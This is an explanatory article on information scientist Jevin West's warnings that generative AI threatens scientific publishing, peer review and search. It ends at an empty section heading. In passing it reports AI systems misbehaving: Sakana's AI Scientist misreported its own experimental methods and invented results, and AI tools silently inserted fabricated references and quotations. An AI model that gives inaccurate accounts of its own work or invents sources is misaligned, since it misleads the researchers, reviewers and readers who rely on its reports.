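# Jevin West on generative AI's threat to scientific publishing and peer review

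## Who is Jevin West, and why does he distrust language models as sources of scientific knowledge?

Jevin West is an information scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle who studies how misinformation spreads among the public and within science. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has warned about large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. He worries that they make scientific-sounding prose almost effortless to produce, while checking it takes as much work as ever. He has often made this case with Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the same university who has worked with him for two decades.

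West came to the subject through his work on citations. He and Bergstrom developed the Eigenfactor, a score that ranks scientific journals by the citations they receive. It gives more weight to citations from journals that themselves score highly, much as Google's PageRank weights links between web pages. Because each journal's score depends on the scores of the journals citing it, the scores are calculated together from the leading eigenvector of a matrix of citations between journals, hence the name. West later extended the method to individual authors. According to AIMOS's *Jevin West*, a short biography from an association for research on research, he mines the text, citations, equations and figures of papers to learn how disciplines arise and how the publication system affects the health of science.

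He is best known to the public for *Calling Bullshit*, a university course and a 2020 book on how numbers and statistics mislead people. Bergstrom and West report in *Who is behind Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?* that more than 130 universities teach the course and that the book has sold over 100,000 copies in English. Their interest in generative AI predates ChatGPT. In 2019 they also built *Which Face Is Real*, a web game in which players try to tell a photograph from a computer-generated face. West co-founded the university's Center for an Informed Public and was its first director. *The Rise of Misinformation In and About Science*, the University of Nevada, Reno's announcement of a lecture he gave there, lists generative AI, irreproducible studies and pseudoscience among the internal threats to science.

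### What he thought was wrong with publishing before ChatGPT

A scientific paper starts as a manuscript. Its authors may post it online as a preprint, which anyone can read before experts have vetted it. They also send it to a journal, where an editor either rejects it or passes it to a few specialists for peer review. The reviewers, usually unpaid, look for errors and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. They rarely repeat the experiments, so they have to trust that the authors did what the manuscript describes. Once the journal publishes the paper, other researchers can cite it, and universities consider those citations when they hire and promote researchers.

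A system that rewards publications and trusts researchers to be honest invites fraud. In a study of organised scientific fraud, Richardson and colleagues describe paper mills as sellers of mass-produced research that is low in quality or fabricated. Brokers take the papers from mills to publishers, and predatory journals print submissions without quality control. The mills' customers want a publication to list on their CVs. Zimmer (2025), writing in *The New York Times*, put the price at hundreds to thousands of dollars and traced the demand to a growing number of young scientists competing for a limited number of research jobs.

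In "Misinformation in and about science", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2021, West and Bergstrom treated fraud as only a small part of the problem. They explained in UW News' *Q&A* (2021), an interview with their university's news service, that scientists, universities, funders and journalists all oversell results because attention is scarce and researchers have strong reasons to be first and to get noticed. West later said in OpenMind's *How the scientific enterprise fuels a culture of misinformation* that university press offices "also play a role in the hype machine."

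The article also describes problems with which findings reach readers. Scientists used to browse printed journals in a library, but now they find papers through search engines and recommender systems, which favour whatever grabs attention and can produce filter bubbles like those on social media. Researchers often leave negative results, such as a drug's failure to cure a disease, unpublished because they bore readers and editors. The published record then overstates how often things work, and false claims can come to be accepted as fact.

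The two thought peer review did "a reasonably good job at filtering out the crackpot papers". They welcomed the speed of preprints during the COVID-19 pandemic but asked journalists to label them as unreviewed. They also noted that some of the most damaging pandemic papers had passed review, including one in *The Lancet* that led to the cancellation of clinical trials and later proved fraudulent. They regarded science as the greatest human invention and did not conclude that it was broken. They backed modest remedies: better public teaching about how science works, and registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the results whatever they are.

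All of these faults existed without AI. The article therefore matters to West's later warnings because it describes the system LLMs would be added to, which already rewarded volume and struggled to check what it received.

### Distributions over words

Sofia Serrano, a doctoral student in computer science at the university, described a language model in UW News' *Q&A* (2024) as "essentially a next-word predictor." In training, software adjusts the model's parameters, an enormous set of numbers, until the model's predictions fit the words that come next in the training text. To write, the model uses the text so far to give every possible next word or word fragment a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Bergstrom and West illustrate this in *Autocomplete in Overdrive* with an unfinished sentence about a horse and a cow that have eaten their fill of grass and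 return home to the "...". Most people complete it with "barn", and so does ChatGPT.

West built his case on this mechanism in a public lecture at Town Hall Seattle on 27 October 2023. In his abstract, published in University of Washington's *Generative Misinformation* (2023), he predicted that AI might make the years before 2023 look like "the good old days" of dealing with misinformation. According to the UW Information School's summary, *In UW public lecture, Jevin West discusses power and pitfalls*, he said in the lecture that LLMs are first of all distributions over word forms and that "they are not models of knowledge." Knowing which sentences people tend to write is different from knowing which sentences are true. A model can still be right so often because people write many true sentences. But where the training text is thin or confused, the model still produces a likely-looking sentence,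 and the basic prediction process has no step that checks it against the world.

This is why West and Bergstrom call a model's false statements "bullshit" rather than the usual "hallucinations". They use the word in a technical sense taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar knows the truth and steers people away from it, while a bullshitter wants to persuade and either doesn't know the truth or doesn't care. They give two objections to "hallucination" in *The Nature of Bullshit*, a lesson from the online course they released in 2025. The word implies that an LLM has perceptions, which they think it does not. It also implies a malfunction, but they argue that a model produces falsehoods the same way it produces truths, by guessing at plausible text and presenting it with confidence. In their guide for instructors, *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, they add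 that the medical term humanises the machines and excuses them.

West had already called generative models "basically B.S.-ers at scale" in a May 2023 radio interview, KNKX's *Sorting real from fake*. Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu wrote the best-known early essay using the term, *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023), without West.

Calling a language model's output bullshit raises a problem, because Bergstrom and West define bullshit as communication *intended* to seem authoritative or persuasive, and a program without experiences presumably has no intentions either. One could attribute the intention to the companies that design chatbots to sound confident. The philosopher Sarah Fisher offers another solution in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), where she counts a model as bullshitting when it answers a factual question without first assessing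 whether the answer is true. By that definition, LLMs can bullshit, but they need not if their developers build in suitable guardrails. This seems the better version of the claim because it keeps West's point about plain text prediction and leaves open whether the point applies to systems that also check their answers.

### Galactica on Brandolini's law

West's favourite example concerns Brandolini's law, a principle that he and Bergstrom teach. Proposed by the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, it holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. In November 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered researchers Galactica, a language model it had trained on scientific literature. According to Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, Meta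 withdrew the model after three days, following reports that it could generate scientific and political misinformation.

Asked to define Brandolini's law, Galactica produced a sentence that West reprinted in a 2023 op-ed in *The Seattle Times* and showed again at Town Hall, with "Not True" inserted after each false element:

- The law is "a theory in economics". It has nothing to do with economics; it is a remark about arguing with nonsense.
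- Its author is "Gianni Brandolini". The surname is right, but the question had supplied it. The first name is wrong.
- He is "a professor at the University of Padua". The university exists, and the professor does not.
- The law states that the smaller an economic unit is, the greater its efficiency. This bears no relation to the real principle.

West's summary was that the chatbot "was bullshitting the bullshit principle."

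Each invented detail is plausible. Laws named after people do tend to come from professors in an academic field, and an Italian surname fits with an Italian first name and an Italian university. A reader who had never heard of Brandolini would notice nothing odd and would have to look up four things to discover that the sentence was worthless. That effort illustrates Brandolini's law, which the answer failed to define. But this is one answer from one short-lived model, so it can't show how often later systems fail in this way.

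Bergstrom and West's larger argument about effort follows from the same asymmetry. They estimate that a convincing fake scientific paper used to take a month and real expertise, and that an LLM can now draft one in seconds. If refuting a fake takes as much work as before while producing one takes almost none, the ratio between the two grows far beyond ten. The weak premise is that refutation won't get easier. The instructor guide itself leaves open, as a question for the class, whether generative AI might also be good at cleaning up bullshit.

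Despite these concerns, West did not oppose the technology. He opened the Town Hall lecture by recommending that people be amazed, scared, critical and practical about it. They should be amazed as they would be at a magic show, even knowing there is a trick, and scared because anyone can now cheaply produce manipulative material and aim it at narrow audiences. They should also be critical, and he said most of his own research time was going into that. They should be practical because "the boat sailed on this technology" and teachers have to adapt; he lets his students use it if they disclose how. His main worry about students was that they were becoming "query engineers, not writers" and losing the thinking that happens while writing. In the KNKX interview, he was also wary of total cynicism, saying that people need the right amount of scepticism but admitting that nobody quite knows how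 much that is.

### Can a word predictor reason?

If LLMs only reproduce patterns of words, they should do badly on problems whose patterns were not in their training data. West tested this with Damian Hodel, a colleague at the Center for an Informed Public. They challenged a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, which reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. Webb and colleagues called this zero-shot reasoning, meaning that the model solved the problems without training on them.

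Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that similar puzzles were in the training data. They also doubted that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine. To test the first point, they altered the paper's letter-string puzzles. In an original puzzle, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the solver must do the same to *i j k l*, giving *i j k m*. Hodel and West widened the step from one letter to two, then also shuffled the alphabet. In their fictional alphabet, which begins *x y l k w b*, the string *x y l k* becomes *x y l b*, because *b* is two places after *k*. The rule is the same, but the puzzle is much less likely to appear on any web page.

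Hodel and West gave GPT-3 fifty examples of each of six puzzle types. When Webb objected that people would find the altered puzzles harder too, they tested 121 undergraduates and added the results in a later version of the paper. The students did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals. With the shuffled alphabet and the wider step, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 per cent on most types. It held up on only two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters, neither of which requires producing a letter that isn't already in the string. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3's earlier success probably owed much to its training data. They used the student results to show that the puzzles were fair, but were careful about comparing people with GPT-3, noting that adults would outscore children on such a test and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason.

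Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. To find the letter two places after *k* in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to count along a list, and language models of that period counted badly. Webb and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4, a later model, on the shuffled puzzles. Plain GPT-4 did significantly worse than people, much as Hodel and West had found with GPT-3. The other version could write and run its own code, which it used to look up letter positions, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the human participants. The instructions did not mention code or counting. Webb and colleagues added that GPT-3 could hardly have memorised the digit matrix task in their original study, because they had invented the task for that study.

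The reply weakens Hodel and West's inference but does not invalidate their measurements, which plain GPT-4 largely reproduced. The two puzzle types that GPT-3 could still solve fit either account, because they require neither an unfamiliar continuation nor counting. The test with code used only 120 problems, so its failure to detect a difference does not establish equality. By 2024, the evidence on GPT-3 was roughly even, while the evidence on newer models leaned towards Webb.

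Mathematics has since supplied much stronger evidence on the general question. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers requires about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can use fewer. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to be 2. Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method, and the exponent result has been formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old problem asks, roughly, whether every bounded linear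 transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The paper settles the problem with a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

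Hodel and West's main objection does not apply here, because a model cannot copy from its training data the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. These results are not evidence about GPT-3, the only model the two tested, and Hodel and West never claimed that no future model could reason. But the 2025 lesson says that LLMs have "no rules of logic" and produce only words in statistically likely orders, which is now wrong as a description of what such systems can achieve. Bergstrom and West did predict in the instructor guide that parts of the course would be "proven incorrect within a year or two." They had already revised it in September 2025 to accept that LLMs can pass a short version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation.

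West's other claim, that fluent text is no evidence of truth, still holds after the proofs, which even give it some support. Evidence for a statement must be more likely when the statement is true than when it is false, and a model writes with much the same polish in both cases. A good record on a particular kind of question is a reason to believe a model's next answer to that kind of question. Confidence in the 2026 results rests largely on Lean and similar programs, which reject a proof with a single invalid step, however well it reads. In formal mathematics this nearly reverses Brandolini's law, because finding a proof is hard and a machine can check it easily. There is no equivalent of Lean for a paper reporting a drug trial or a field survey. Its readers depend on reviewers who work from the text and mostly trust that the trial or survey took place.

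## What does West warn that AI-written papers will do to the scientific literature?

West made his fullest case against AI-written papers in two co-authored texts. One is a position statement in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), in which four groups of scientists each stated a position and then replied to the others. West signed his group's statement with Bergstrom and Emily Bender, the University of Washington linguist who led the group. An earlier version appeared in a 2023 preprint, *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* The other text is *The AI Scientist*, Lesson 12 of Bergstrom and West's 2025 online course.

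### Papers as messages

Bender, Bergstrom and West consider three jobs that enthusiasts want to give LLMs: searching the literature, doing research and writing it up. They see little need for LLMs in searching, because academic search engines already find relevant papers and older software can extract key sentences from them. They worry that generated summaries will omit important points and that errors will end up in the training data of later models. For research, they expect small models built and tested for a single task to work better than LLMs and be easier to understand. They reject using LLMs in place of survey participants, since anyone studying people's opinions has to ask people.

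The three argue that writing is part of research, because scientists form and refine their ideas as they write. They are responding to scientists who hope that LLMs will take over the drudgery of writing and leave more time for research. Someone who has to explain why a conclusion follows from the data may find that it doesn't. A generated manuscript can look much like one a scientist wrote, even if nobody has worked through the reasoning in this way.

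They also criticize how LLMs write literature reviews. A scholar reads a paper and reports its findings, whereas an LLM produces a claim and then predicts which citations tend to accompany such claims. "At best, LLMs gesticulate toward the shoulders of giants," they write. At worst, the LLM fabricates a reference. In the preprint, though not in the journal version, they also argue that a human-written introduction assures readers that its author knows the field, and that readers lose this assurance if LLMs write introductions.

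They warn that ordinary researchers may trade quality for speed because their careers depend on publishing. If everyone consults the same few models, scientists may also converge on similar hypotheses. Worse, people acting in bad faith could "generate nonsense at scale with minimal cost." Lazy authors could send machine-written papers to dozens of weak journals, and predatory publishers could fake the reviews. Others could overwhelm a particular journal, or even a whole field, with fake submissions, or target one scientist with a flood of machine-written criticism on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. The three add that none of this is an argument against using LLMs appropriately.

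All of this rests on a view that the three explain in their reply to the other groups: papers are only "messages that we send one another" in pursuit of science's goal, which is to understand the world. They say one more paper a day is not progress for science in the way that one more car a day is progress for a car factory.

Bergstrom and West develop this idea in Lesson 12 by contrasting two uses of AI. David Baker, a colleague at their university who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, used a model to design proteins that do things no natural protein does. His group then made the proteins in the laboratory to test the designs. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, built a system called the AI Scientist to carry out the whole research process, from the idea to the finished paper and its review. Bergstrom and West regard Baker's work as an example of AI transforming science and Sakana's as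 "merely hype".

Their first reason is quality, because the system misreported the methods of its own experiments in ways that a reader without expertise could easily miss. Their second is that "even if machines could write rigorous papers", what counts is the understanding people gain, and thousands more papers would make good work harder to find.

Bergstrom and West accept LLMs for handling data, proofreading and coding, provided that a person checks everything and takes responsibility for it. As an example of unchecked use, they cite a 2024 paper on surgery in infants, in which a summary of treatment breaks off into "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information". Evidently no author, reviewer or editor had read the sentence. The journal later retracted the paper, though for lack of patient consent rather than for the AI text. Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist,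 keeps a list of other papers with undeclared AI text. Such lists catch only careless authors, since anyone who rereads the text can delete the giveaway.

The objection about quality weakens as models improve, and it already no longer holds in mathematics after the proofs of late 2026. The objection about understanding doesn't depend on quality, but it is weaker than Bergstrom and West suggest. If papers are messages, a correct one can still inform its readers when a machine wrote it. Mathematicians can learn from the five-page counterexample to the invariant subspace problem whether or not a person found it. The idea that papers are messages better supports the objection to volume, because a message is useless to a reader who never finds it or has no time to check it.

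### Three rival positions

In the paper by Binz and colleagues, Eric Schulz's group compares an LLM to a knowledgeable research assistant who can do phenomenal work but makes mistakes. Human colleagues also err, plagiarise and fabricate, and science already has rules for dealing with that, which require researchers to check results, cite sources and disclose their methods. The group reported that their writing and coding had improved since they adopted LLMs, though they admitted that their experience might be biased. They had GPT-4 write the first draft of their position from meeting notes.

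Schulz's group also challenged the description of LLMs as models of word distributions. That description leaves out the later training, in which developers use human feedback and examples of instructions to make the raw model useful. On small specialised models, the group replied that scientists choose LLMs because one tool does many jobs, so nobody has to build or learn a new one each time. The invariant subspace result supports this point, since it came from a Claude model rather than a tool built for mathematics.

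West, Bender and Bergstrom rejected the comparison with an assistant because people can learn from their mistakes and answer for them, while a tool's user has to catch its errors. They also argued that using an LLM for a first draft breaks the rules against plagiarism, because nobody can tell where its sentences came from. By that standard, Schulz's group had broken the rules in the same article. The standard seems too strict, since a sentence can be untraceable without being copied. Both groups thought science needed no new rules on LLMs. Schulz's group thought the existing rules allowed most uses with proper checking, and West's thought they already ruled out the worst ones.

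Marco Marelli's group took a middle position based on transparency, accountability and fairness. They agreed with West's group that LLMs are tools and warned that checking the text might take up all the time saved in writing it. But they thought prohibition would lead scientists to use LLMs secretly, and preferred that authors disclose which model they used and how. They also noted a benefit that West's group did not discuss, which is that LLMs can reduce the disadvantage for scientists who have to publish in English as a second language.

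Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman asked what people should want from AI once its technical faults are gone. They argued that science now involves so much reading and analysis that making research less laborious would be a great benefit. But they would reserve two roles for people, choosing which problems matter and understanding the answers. An AI that predicted nature accurately without advancing human knowledge might satisfy an engineer, but it would not achieve the aim of basic science. Schulz's group disagreed about the choice of problems and saw no reason to refuse an AI's help if it proved good at picking fruitful topics.

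Botvinick and Gershman share West's view that science exists for human understanding, yet they welcome automation of most of the work. West's warning therefore also depends on the claim that easily produced papers will overwhelm the people who have to read them.

### What 1,000 cheap papers would cost

Sakana's AI Scientist provides rough numbers for that claim. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the company's own paper, puts the cost at about $15 per paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* and confirmed the price, reporting $6 to $15 per paper plus 3.5 hours of human work.

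Suppose each paper goes to two reviewers and each spends four hours on it. The number of reviewers is an assumption, but four hours is the median for a first review in *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey that also values a reviewer's time at $179 per review.

| | Producing 1,000 papers | Reviewing them once |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $15,000 in computing | $358,000 in reviewers' time |
| Human work | up to 3,500 hours | 8,000 hours |

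Reviewing the papers costs about 24 times as much money as producing them, more than the factor of ten in Brandolini's law. It takes only a little over twice as many hours, although someone producing papers in bulk could presumably reuse the setup and spend much less than 3.5 hours on each. The result also depends on the assumed reviewing time. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers worldwide worked more than 100 million hours in 2020. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* reports that this estimate assumes six hours per review, which would raise the 8,000 hours in the table to 12,000.

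Either figure is tiny compared with 100 million hours. A thousand papers could paralyse one journal but would hardly affect science as a whole. At eight hours per paper, it would take 125,000 papers, generated for less than $2 million, to use up 1 per cent of the world's reviewing time. Reviewers are also getting harder to find. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) reports that on ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 but 22 per cent in 2024. At the 2024 rate, editors would have to send about 9,000 invitations to get the 2,000 reviews.

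The weakest assumption is that every paper reaches reviewers. Editors reject many submissions themselves, and they could have dismissed within minutes much of what Beel and colleagues got from the AI Scientist. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Some manuscripts contained invented results, and one section consisted of the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the quality to that of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline." Such papers waste little time compared with those that are good enough to pass a first look but not good enough to publish.

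The system has since moved into that range. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report submitting three papers from a newer version to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, and the team judged that none of its papers was good enough for the main conference. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but someone who only wanted publications could skip that selection and leave it to the reviewers. Lu and colleagues list overwhelmed peer review among the risks of their work.

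### More papers and less informative prose

Researchers have so far used LLMs in ways that are less dramatic than full automation and much more common. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about two million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most of the sciences and social sciences. To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite pre-ChatGPT abstracts, measured how its word choice differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in newer abstracts. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the point when the author adopted LLMs, then compared the author's later output with that of similar researchers who had not adopted them.

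Adopters then posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, 53 per cent more on bioRxiv and 60 per cent more on SSRN. The gains were largest for those who probably found English hardest. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated increases of 43 to 89 per cent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern is what Marelli's group expected. So part of the extra volume West fears is work by scientists whom the language barrier used to slow down.

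The results on writing quality support West. Among papers without signs of LLM use, those in more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among LLM-assisted papers, those in more complex prose were less likely to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference. They concluded that polished LLM prose often disguises weak research. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like ChatGPT, which would produce the same pattern even if the research were no worse. On either explanation, editors can no longer infer as much from good prose as they used to, as predicted in the dropped passage about introductions.

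Mathijs de Vaan, a co-author of the study, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that reviewers have more articles to assess and that the weaker ones now "look really good on the outside." Another co-author, the arXiv co-founder Paul Ginsparg, said in a comment quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) that moderators often can't recognise AI slop even by skimming the full text. He called it an "existential threat" to the system.

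The evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted LLMs cited slightly newer and less famous work, and more books, which suggests that LLMs broadened their reading. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 41 million papers in which scientists using AI tools published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank. Both findings can be true, since researchers may read more widely and still work on the same popular problems. The term "AI tools" also covers much more than LLMs.

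Kusumegi and colleagues caution that their output figures may not show cause and effect. Researchers chose whether to use LLMs, and those who did may have been about to publish more anyway. The method also dates adoption from a posted paper, so prolific authors have more chances to be counted as adopters. It misses anyone who heavily edited the model's text, and the data end before the more capable recent models.

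Bergstrom has since published, without West, a possible explanation for the trade of quality for speed. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model a researcher who explores a project, learns its value *v*, and then drops it or develops it for a time *t*. Developing it yields *v·u(t)*, where *u* rises towards 1 with diminishing returns. The best time to stop is when another hour on the project would add no more than *λ*, the average yield of an hour of work overall (*v·u′(t) = λ*). If an LLM shortens chores such as formatting and drafting, *λ* rises and the researcher stops sooner, even if the LLM makes no mistakes.

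Suppose, for illustration, that exploration and chores take two months per project, and that *b* further months of refinement capture a share 1 − e^(−*b*) of the project's value. The best plan is to refine for about 1.5 months, which captures 78 per cent of the value. If an LLM cuts the two months to one, the best plan is to refine for about 1.1 months, which captures 68 per cent. The researcher then finishes a paper every 2.1 months instead of every 3.5, but each paper is less thorough.

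But the total value produced per month rises by about 43 per cent in this example, so "less well" does not necessarily mean worse for science. The model leaves out reviewers' and readers' time, so West would have to show that the loss occurs there. Thoroughness also increases in the model when LLMs speed up the refinement itself, for instance by making extra checks faster.

### Formulaic papers from public health data

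The best evidence of harm to the literature comes from public health data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of thousands of Americans, and anyone can download the results. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found many NHANES papers built to one template, linking a single factor to a single disease even where many factors matter together. In *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, Ide and Nakayama (2026) cite the study's count of about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

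*Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* explains how someone could mass-produce these papers by listing the survey's hundreds of variables, correlating them with one another and writing up whatever is statistically significant. By the usual standard, about one test in 20 gives a significant result when there is nothing to find. Testing 100 factors against 50 diseases takes 5,000 tests, so about 250 would look like discoveries even if no factor affected any disease. Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when they run many tests, but a reader who sees only one of the 250 papers can't know about the other 4,999 tests. A reviewer who checks the data and the calculation will find nothing wrong, because the data are genuine and the calculation is correct.

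The same approach works with other datasets. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises similar concerns about papers from the UK Biobank, a large store of genetic and health data, and from the Global Burden of Disease studies. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, note reports that such manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. According to Ide and Nakayama, two publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, responded by refusing studies based on NHANES alone.

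The evidence that LLMs caused the surge is mostly circumstantial. Suchak and colleagues suggested that AI-assisted workflows and paper mills were partly responsible. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* argues that mills stand to gain more than most from generative AI, because their business depends on writing manuscripts in bulk. Some mills may also use it to avoid attention. Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing* (2026) describes fake papers whose text and AI-generated laboratory images are dull enough to seem credible. But ordinary statistical software can run the NHANES correlations, and an inexperienced researcher could write a paper on them honestly.

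None of these studies measures how much of the growth is fraud. Software that looks for words typical of LLMs would flag a paper by an honest epidemiologist who used ChatGPT to improve her English, and it could miss one from a paper mill that rewrote the output. To tell the two apart, an editor would need to know who did the analysis, how many other tests they ran and whether anyone paid to be an author, and none of that is in the manuscript.

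## How do fabricated references spread, and how common have they become?

Several teams have now counted fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist. These references are among the easiest AI errors to count because an editor can check whether each cited work exists without knowing who did the analysis or who paid to be an author.

### How a model produces one

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine an AI-generated citation. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, pages 351 to 378. No such article exists, but Schleider does study single-session interventions, the other two have published with her, and the title shares words with their real titles. The volume number fits the year, and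 the DOI, the code that should lead to the article online, starts the way that journal's DOIs do.

Next-word prediction explains all of this. After a passage about single-session therapy, the most likely surname is that of someone who writes about it. The names most likely to follow are that person's usual co-authors, and the most likely title uses their usual vocabulary. These details fit together whether or not the article exists. The model usually predicts the details of a famous paper correctly because they appear many times in its training text.

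Error rates in tests of chatbots vary widely. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a test in which ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6 per cent of its references on scientific topics with broad consensus. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 with rates between 19.9 and 91.4 per cent. Those experiments are now mostly of historical interest, and they measured what chatbots wrote before any author could check it.

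Models fabricate quotations in the same way. When Bergstrom and West asked ChatGPT for leftist critiques of Western civilisation, it produced a line attributed to Noam Chomsky that called neoliberalism "the root of the problems" of modern societies. The line sounds like Chomsky, but he never said it.

In *Blue Links Matter*, a lesson from their 2025 course, Bergstrom and West explain that a model answering from its training data cannot name its sources because it has none in the usual sense. Many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant pages and adds their text to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The model can then copy an author and title from a record instead of guessing. But it still composes the answer word by word, so it can garble the entry or attach it to a claim that the source doesn't support. Bergstrom and West cite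 a test of such tools in which the share of incorrect or non-existent sources ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok, though both products have changed a great deal since.

AI tools sometimes add fabricated references to papers even when authors haven't asked for sources. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that this happened to Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University. He used an AI tool to polish a paper, and it silently added a nonexistent source. Topaz said he learned of it only when the journal queried the reference.

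### Memon and West on polluted search

West's main contribution on invented sources is *Search engines post-ChatGPT* (Memon and West, 2024), a commentary he wrote with Shahan Ali Memon, a doctoral student at his university. They asked two AI search tools, Perplexity and Arc Search, about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", a theory that does not exist. Both tools gave confident explanations with fake citations, which Memon and West call "hallu-citations". A traditional search engine would typically have reported that it found no match.

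An AI answer can also cite a real source and still be wrong. In response to the query "problems with abort", Google's experimental AI search said that women who had abortions were four times as likely to develop an infection. This reversed the finding in the *Texas Tribune* article it cited, which gave that figure for women who continued a pregnancy after their waters had broken too early, compared with those who ended it.

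Memon and West's larger worry was a feedback loop. Someone posts generated text online, and a search engine indexes it. An AI search tool then uses that text as a source for a new answer, which someone else may post. With each round it becomes harder to find out where a claim came from. They compared this to "a dream within a dream." As early signs, they noted that Google had indexed answers from Quora's chatbot and that Google Scholar, the academic search engine, had indexed papers written entirely by ChatGPT.

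Their examples are a handful of searches from late 2023 and early 2024, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. The two expected many of the problems to disappear as the technology matured. The commentary discloses that West sat on the board of Consensus, a start-up that uses generative AI to search research papers. Some of the problems have lasted. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that AI search engines still give inconsistent answers when people reword a question, and suggests that their reliance on less popular websites may cause inaccuracies.

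Haider and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched Google Scholar for two stock ChatGPT phrases, including "as of my last knowledge update", and retrieved 227 papers. In 139 of them, the authors had apparently used ChatGPT without saying so. Most of the 139 were in journals outside the main scholarly indexes, but 19 were in indexed journals. More than half dealt with health, the environment or computing. The 20 health papers appeared at 46 web addresses, so many would remain online even if the original journals retracted them. The search can't show how common such papers are, but it shows that Google Scholar lists them beside reviewed research and gives readers no way to filter them out.

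Google Scholar can help fabricated references spread. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar finds a work in a bibliography but can't match it to a document, it creates a bare entry for the work. A careful author or a chatbot with web search may then look up a fabricated reference, find that entry, and take it as confirmation that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries with no real publication behind them.

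False references can spread without AI. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* retells the story of Dr O. Uplavici, a supposed expert whose name is really the Czech title of an article, meaning "On dysentery". Authors copied the mistaken citation from one another without reading the original, and a standard zoological catalogue added the "Dr". LLMs have made it much quicker to create false references.

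### How many there are

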